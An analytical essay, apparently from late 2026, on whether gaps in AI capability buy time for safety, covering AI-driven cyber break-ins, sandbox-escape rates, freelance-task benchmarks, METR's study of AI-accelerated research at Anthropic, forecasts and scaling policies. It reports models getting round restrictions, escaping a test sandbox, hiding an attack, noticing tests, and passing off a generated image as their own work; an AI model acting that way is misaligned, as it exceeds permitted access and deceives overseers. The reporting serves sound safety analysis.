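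Anthropic found much less trouble when it monitored ordinary use. Its July system card reports that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get round restrictions while working for Anthropic's staff. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no sign of pursuing an aim of its own. But even a rate of 0.01% would mean a hundred such attempts in a million outputs. A low rate in ordinary work also does not rule out serious incidents elsewhere, and Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins six days after publishing that figure.

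### Why the damage stayed small

None of these incidents came close to Chin's threshold for a catastrophe. The harm in the published accounts was unauthorised access to a modest number of organisations' systems. Supporters of the buffer claim can say they would expect this from systems that lack general competence. Transformer and others who think narrow skill is dangerous can reply that uneven systems have already attacked real companies, sometimes without human instruction.

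To choose between these readings, we need to know why the damage stopped where it did, because counting the incidents helps little. If we treat the Hugging Face incident and the four Anthropic break-ins as five independent trials, each with the same chance of ending in catastrophe, then five trials without one rule out, at the 95% level, only a chance above about 45% per incident. Neither side thinks the chance is that high, so the count should barely change what either believes.

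The agents' aims seem to have done a great deal to limit the attack at Hugging Face. An agent trying to understand a scoring system has no obvious reason to go on to attack a hospital or a power grid. That limit would disappear if a person gave equally skilled agents a destructive goal. The agents also failed to keep the attack secret for more than a few days, and a system trying to escape human control permanently would have to hide its actions much better. This supports the deficit premise for loss of control, but secrecy matters less to a criminal who wants only to steal data and leave.

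A wider version of the reassuring argument rests on models already on sale. In June 2026 Epoch AI described sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the idea that a high score makes disaster imminent. It is weaker evidence that a missing skill prevented disaster, because real networks may have much better defences than test networks, safeguards may have blocked many attackers, and criminals may need time to learn what a new model can do.

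Defenders also used the models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic through 2026 to find flaws before attackers did. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Mozilla's scans still found bugs at roughly twice the rate with Mythos 5.2 as with Mythos 5.1, so the earlier rounds had missed a lot. In May, Anthropic's researchers expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. Defenders had that long to repair the flaws such models could find, which is less than the 18 months in the earlier example of a developer that notices a danger and responds.

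Developers can also change what agents are inclined to do without making them less capable. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that is supposed to confine a program. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without getting out. Help Net Security gives the share of tasks in which each model used files or passwords from outside:

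| Model | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Between June and November, the rate for the Mythos models fell by more than 90% while their hacking skills improved, so the protection in the later models came from their behaviour rather than from a lack of skill. That behaviour would be more reassuring if it were known to hold outside tests, but Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

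## Evidence from real work, including AI research

Benchmark tasks leave out much of what makes a job hard, such as vague briefs, awkward file formats, and the need to satisfy whoever is paying for the work. If skill on tests carries over badly to such work, AI systems are less competent than their scores suggest, and the deficit premise is more likely to hold than benchmark results imply.

### Whole freelance jobs

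The broadest test of complete jobs is the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added a few projects from elsewhere. They kept 240 of the 550 projects, in fields such as animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

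An agent gets the brief and the input files and must produce the finished work. Three human judges compare it with the professional's version, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but because nearly everything failed, agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time.

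The best agent at launch, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. Yet Mazeika and colleagues cite research from the same period in which models nearly matched humans on single tasks common to many professions, such as writing and searching the web. The agents mostly failed in ways a client would notice at once. Nearly half of the work was of poor quality, more than a third was incomplete, and 18% had problems such as corrupt or empty files. In one kind of failure, a video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

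Scores have since risen a great deal:

| System | Automation rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
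| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Better equipment accounts for some of the early rise. The original spending limit was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Freelancers have comparable tools, so the newer setup is arguably fairer, but comparisons with the 2.5% figure are inexact.

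The last four scores come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which does not state who judged the work. If an AI did, the scores could be much too high. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI systems are still bad at using such software. Anthropic's scores seem unlikely to be inflated that much, though, because its score for Fable 5.1 is only slightly higher than the one human judges gave Fable 5.

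If the figures are comparable, Fable 5.2 passed about 99 of the 240 projects, while a model released ten weeks earlier passed about 43. A gain this large in ten weeks would weaken the duration premise. The projects need a wide range of skills, and all but ten are private, so Anthropic could not have trained on most of the answers, though it could have trained on similar freelance work. Fable 5.2 still failed more than half the projects, and the index excludes work that involves talking to a client, joining a team or waiting months for a result.

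The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Models could finish in minutes some code or digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music or play-testing a real-time game, which a professional does quickly. Time horizons are therefore of little use for this kind of work, because they are based on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer.

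### How AI research could close other gaps

A model that can't transcribe music will stay that way until somebody works on the problem. AI research is the one narrow skill that could change this, and the system wouldn't have to be general at the start:

1. A model becomes good at the checkable parts of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. The developer's researchers use it to try more ideas in the same time.
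3. Some of the ideas improve training, for example by finding a usable score for a judgement task or by simulating a kind of work at which the model is weak.
4. The next model has some of the skills its predecessor lacked, and it is also better at research.
5. The researchers repeat the process with the new model, faster than before.

Some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

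The process could stall at several points. Faster coding helps only as far as coding was the obstacle. If a share f of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If coding takes half the time on a project, making it ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would at most double the project's speed.

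Researchers can partly avoid this limit by changing how they work, for instance by running a quick experiment instead of thinking for longer. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculated what this implies, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code is a poor substitute for their other work, they would spend less of their time coding as it got faster. Coding would then have to be at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and each researcher would be 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time on it, and coding would need to be only 4.2 times as fast.

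Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that his team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. On that view, most of the extra code is low-effort experimentation, and the amount of merged code greatly overstates its value.

Even if researchers become much faster, the third step may not work for weaknesses that depend on the world outside the laboratory. Toner's colleague, who manages research money through a university's awkward websites, knows things that no experiment at Anthropic would reveal. Experiments also need computing power, and a developer might use all of it to make models even better at coding. The loop would then run quickly without fixing the models' other weaknesses.

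### METR's study inside Anthropic

Evidence on the second step, whether AI makes researchers faster, was poor until recently. In a randomised trial, models from early 2025 slowed down experienced programmers, and METR reports that newer models speed them up. But the trial has become unreliable. METR (2026) quotes a developer who withheld tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, because the trial might have required him or her to do them without AI. Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most makes the trial underestimate its benefit.

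Surveys, by contrast, probably overestimate the benefit of AI. In a METR survey (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that people in earlier research had overestimated the benefit.

METR then got much better data by working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results on 5 November. According to METR's report, which thezvi quotes at length, its researchers had access to test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff numbers, records of how much code teams produced, and about 15 interviews.

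They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

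Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI. If the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would then be 1.2, so research would be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This helps explain an apparent conflict with Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. The two figures could both be roughly right because they have different baselines. METR still judged that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

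METR was confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both findings can be true, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. But they make the 80% figure look less certain.

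The index may overstate the acceleration. METR warns that it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look fast. If the normal pace was a quarter higher than the one measured for those years, the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.5. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, reports that METR is even less sure how the acceleration affects broader, less clearly defined tasks. It also lists reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

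Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

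The study raises another problem for the warning premise, because part of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, whose training ended between July and October. As thezvi concedes, an outsider who tracked only public models could have argued that the only change of pace was a jump with the Mythos models. So the detection delay D may be longer for governments than for the developer, and nobody outside Anthropic would know by how much.

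### Messier results at OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on tasks their own staff had given to AI. Naam calculated in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that AI had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

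Naam compared these figures with the 80% time horizons that people infer from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

Some of the shortfall arises because the people METR times are new to each task. Naam notes that someone who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. If that explained a factor of ten, the remaining shortfall would be about 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. With horizons doubling every four months, real tasks would be only seven or eight months behind the benchmark. Without this adjustment for familiarity, OpenAI's shortfall is five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is growing, which means that performance on real work would never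 catch up if the trend continued. He finds that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

OpenAI's results on longer tasks look better. Its success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, to 46%. If success fell with task length at the average rate METR found, a system that completes 80% of 16-minute tasks would complete only about a third of three-hour tasks. So success seems to fall more slowly with length at OpenAI than on METR's tasks. One explanation is that many short requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as the researcher not writing down something they knew. That would keep the 80% horizon very short even as the system got much better at long tasks. It would also fit the Remote Labor Index, where length made no difference.

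A more direct test is to give AI agents a whole research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, the judges were comparing the results with their own answers, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Still, the agents failed at the part of research that Anthropic's index doesn't measure.

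### Fast progress without good judgement

Anthropic's research can be twice as fast even though agents produce research that experts reject, mostly because Anthropic's researchers are still involved. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. McCandlish, summarising METR's findings, said that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

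Suppose a researcher spends six days of a ten-day project writing code and running experiments, and the other four deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI cuts the six days to one, the project takes five days and research moves twice as fast, even if the AI is useless at the other four days' work. Kirgis and colleagues in effect measured what AI could do without the researcher.

An unreliable assistant can also save a lot of time when its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose an agent gets a two-hour task right half the time, and describing the task and checking the answer takes 15 minutes. A researcher who tries the agent first, and does the work by hand when it fails, needs an average of 75 minutes instead of 120. That is 1.6 times as fast, even though the agent's success rate on such tasks is far below 80%. This works only when checking is quick. If the agent's mistake is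 a poor choice of research direction, the researcher may not find out for months.

METR's and Naam's findings are compatible and bear on different parts of the buffer claim. Naam's evidence supports the deficit premise, because AI systems still fail at much of AI research without help. METR's evidence weakens the duration premise, because a developer that keeps its researchers can speed up its progress while that deficit remains.

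The ten-day example also shows how the acceleration could level off. Once AI has cut the coding to one day, judgement takes up four of the remaining five. Eliminating that last day of coding would speed up research by only another 25%. Further gains would have to come from better judgement, which the evaluation designs that METR's staff found useless were meant to test. But judgement would by then be the biggest obstacle in the developer's own business, and Mollick's argument about bottlenecks suggests that the developer would put great effort into removing it. METR saw no evidence that limits in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about such limits several times during the study and was not confident.

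### Whether the loop sustains itself

A pace of research that has doubled does not necessarily keep increasing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill (METR, July 2026), discusses a new paper that models whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

A stripped-down version of the problem needs only two numbers. Let s be how many times faster research becomes with each new generation of models, and d how many times as much research each generation needs compared with the one before, since the easy improvements go first. If the first generation takes time T₁, the nth takes

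Tₙ = T₁ × (d/s)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose T₁ is 12 months and d is 1.5. If s is 2, the next three generations take 9 months, 6.75 months and about 5 months, and the whole endless series fits into four years. Real progress would not follow the formula that far, because experiments take a minimum time however fast the researchers are. If s is only 1.2, the next three generations take 15 months, almost 19 months and more than 23 months. AI makes researchers faster with each generation in both cases, but in the second case the problems get harder more quickly than the researchers speed up.

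METR's estimate can't distinguish these cases, because it gives one total for about a year and little information about how much each new model added. The figure rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included newer unreleased models, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the rise isn't good evidence that the acceleration is itself growing. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because they came from casual polls and a speedup for one person doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company.

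A single, lasting doubling in the speed of progress on the missing skill would cut the 24 months in the earlier example to 12, and the developer, who needs 18, would not be ready in time. AI might also speed up work on protections that are software repairs, but it would do much less to speed up a new law. For a skill such as laboratory judgement, nobody has measured progress well enough to say whether its speed has doubled.

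## What experts forecast about the gap

A developer that needs 18 months to notice and respond to a danger has to plan around a forecast, because it can't wait to see how long a weakness lasts. Published forecasts for general AI range from 2027 to the end of the century. Part of that range comes from different definitions of "general", which are little help in judging how long the gap will last. The rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

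### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016. Their combined forecasts gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing each of three tasks by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help.

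AI Impacts also asks two questions about general ability. One is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when all occupations will be fully automatable. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

| Year of answers | Every task | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
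| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from the fourth edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes that edition.

The two columns are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Slow adoption doesn't explain the difference. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes the instructions for the question about tasks, which tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and the question about occupations also concerns what machines could do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, describe the later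 date as one that also requires economic deployment. That seems to be a mistake. (By the review's own account, language models did most of the drafting, and researchers checked and revised it.)

According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, some participants answered the question about tasks and others the question about occupations, so the answers can differ without any individual being inconsistent. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the answers differ so much. Perhaps "task" suggests something short and well defined, while "occupation" makes people think of everything a nurse or a plumber does. Changing the wording moves the 2024 date by 56 years, about three times as much as eight years of AI progress moved the date for every task.

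Sarma and colleagues report that even different framings of the same definition can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. If someone gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 50, the date when the chance reaches 50% comes entirely from the curve.

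Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest survey replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also date from December 2024, a few months before METR measured time horizons of about an hour.

### The last weakness sets the date

A date for "every task" is a forecast of when the last weakness disappears, which can be much later than the date for a typical one. Suppose AI has 100 separate weaknesses, and each has a 99% chance of disappearing by 2035. If they are independent, the chance that all of them have gone by then is

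0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

A researcher who believed this would expect AI to be able to do every task only after 2035, but would be almost certain that any particular weakness would be gone by then. So the survey's 2042 date isn't an estimate of how long the weakness that prevents a given harm will last, because the harm may depend on a skill that AI acquires early or on the last one it acquires.

Forecasts for typical work are much earlier. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88%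 to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. As a rough check, extending the rise in log-odds implied by 60% and 70% gives a success rate of about 92% at the start of 2030.

They found that abilities mostly improved gradually across many tasks, and saw little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. That would support the warning premise if it also held for dangerous skills. But they chose tasks that a language model could attempt in text and counted minimally sufficient work as success, so the forecast leaves out many of the weaknesses people expect to last. Gradual progress on separate tasks can also produce sudden progress on a project that requires all of them, as it did in AISI's simulated attacks.

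### Wording and definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific, measurable predictions about AI, and later checks their accuracy. Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article describes this as the best available attempt to predict a subject that nobody can predict with much confidence.

Even so, FRI misreported some forecasts from LEAP, its panel of experts. The figures were for which of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) would best match reality, but FRI presented them as the chances of each scenario happening. These are different because a scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true. FRI agreed to correct the wording after a reader objected in a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

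AGI may already exist under a looser definition than "every task". In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the results show that a date for AGI means little without a definition.

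Metaculus, a public forecasting website, keeps separate questions for weaker and stronger versions of AGI. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasts on such questions had fallen from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or around 2030, even where the criteria included robotics. Expert surveys have moved both ways over a longer period. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 with a median between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts got 2061 in 2016, though the two surveys used different definitions and samples.

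### The AI Futures Project

The earliest dates among prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI speeding up AI research so much that AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly everything, by early 2028.

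Forecasters later treated the gap as a reason to expect more time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. The risk expert Malcolm Murray, quoted in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays The Guardian, said many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

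AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple formula for this kind of forecast. Let u be how many times faster AI makes programmers today, U the speedup at which an automated coder exists, and T the time in which u − 1 doubles. The remaining time is then

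t = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and T = 5 months, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. But he thought u could be as low as 1.04, which would give about 44 months. If u is 2 and T is 3.6 months, a figure the post derives from Anthropic's staff surveys, the result is 15 months. The formula's results can therefore differ by more than two years, even with inputs that are consistent with the evidence.

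In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that three methods gave similar dates. METR then published its study of Anthropic, which the group calculates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) implies AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in their fastest model. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

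Most of their simpler extrapolations predict the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or its index overstates progress, several methods will be wrong at once.

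Even people who share the concern disagree about the size of the change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some forecasters are overreacting. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless somebody slowed development. Mother Jones points out that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle, and that even within it, most people expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

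### How past forecasts turned out

Several recent forecasts underestimated AI progress, including Cotra's for time horizons and the AI Futures Project's for the speedup from AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

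The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* also underestimated the pace of progress. It guessed that models would need time horizons of about six months to double the speed of a company's research, and that they might reach them in early 2028. METR estimated a roughly doubled pace at Anthropic in autumn 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about a working week. The two speeds aren't defined in quite the same way, but if the comparison is even roughly right, AI needed far less ability than expected to double the pace.

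Other forecasts were too fast. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, a development the scenario predicted for two years after publication would take 27 to 34 months. In November, they found that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The August figure covers a range of predictions, while the November figure covers only the AI speedup, so the scenario can be too fast overall but too slow on its most important prediction.

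Kokotajlo's record before that was good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews a 2021 post in which he described the next five years. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. However, the reviewer volunteered on *AI 2027*, and one good record among many forecasters could be partly luck.

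We can't tell from this evidence whether the long forecasts are wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from, and nobody can score a forecast for 2042 yet. The forecasts that underestimated progress mostly concerned work that is easy to check. A forecaster who made that mistake could still be right that AI will take decades to acquire judgement or laboratory skill.

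### Disagreement that definitions don't explain

The AI Futures Project and AI Impacts survey forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. The project's 35–65% chance before 2028 is for AI that can automate white-collar work, while the survey's 2042 forecast is for AI that can do every task, including physical ones. The survey's answers are also almost two years older than METR's report on Anthropic. But Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains even when people use the same definition and have the same information. People with similar training who work in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions, so they must expect the gap to close at different times.

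One key question is whether faster AI research will remove AI's remaining weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting in general. Estimates rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, for scenarios in which AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. Most of them therefore doubted that even AI this good at research would triple the pace of progress.

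Forecasters also disagree about which company's data to rely on. Naam thinks real work at OpenAI and Google contradicts forecasts of short timelines, and he uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less. The AI Futures Project's revision relies mainly on data from Anthropic, so both could be describing their evidence correctly.

For someone who has to prepare, the early end of a forecast matters more than the median. These were the August forecasts for an automated coder:

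| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters differ by only five months on the first column but by 40 years on the last. Even Lifland, who expected the slowest progress, gave a 10% chance of an automated coder within ten months, much sooner than the 18 months in the earlier example. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were forecasting a much more demanding milestone. Their median was 2047, but they also gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

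## How developers and governments rely on missing capabilities

Developers can plan around forecasts, but they mostly rely on tests when deciding whether to release a model. If a model fails the tests for a dangerous skill, the developer treats that as a reason to release it without the strictest protections. This applies the buffer claim to one skill at a time. Developers publish much of their reasoning, so outsiders can check how well the warning premise holds in practice.

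### Inability arguments

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The simplest is an inability argument, that the system can't cause the harm. The others are that outside controls would stop the system, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, and that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. Developers could mostly rely on inability arguments for the fairly weak models of 2024.

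A model's failure on a test supports an inability argument only if three conditions hold. The tests must cover the ways the harm could happen, including those that involve a human partner. The testers must draw out everything the model can do, by giving it good tools, extra training and many attempts, because someone else may do so after release. The model's current capabilities must also fall short of dangerous ones by a margin that lasts until the next test.

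All of these conditions have caused trouble in 2026. GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose about fivefold when OpenAI changed two settings, and Mythos Preview completed an attack on AISI's second network only a few weeks after failing to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists that these capabilities could be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models get bigger.

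### A margin with a number on it

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set an explicit safety margin. Anthropic promised to test its models each time their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level.

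Suppose a model triggers the test at 10 units of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 60. A model trained with 9.9 units doesn't trigger it. Anthropic has to test again by 39.6 units, four times as much, and at that point the model triggers the test. Effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of about 1.5 to reach 60 units. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, which is an invented figure, that would take about two months.

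Two months is far too short to build protections that take a year. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic therefore promised to pause training and deployment of any model that triggered the test before the protections were ready. A pause stops the closing time C from running out, at least for Anthropic's own models, so the margin only had to last long enough for staff to run the tests and read the results.

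The sixfold figure was a guess, since nobody knew how dangerous skills grow with effective compute. A later version of the policy, from October 2024, dropped the fixed margin and had staff informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests. Anthropic also changed a promise about its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are increasingly strict sets of protections. As Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts, the company had promised to define ASL-4, including its early-warning tests, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

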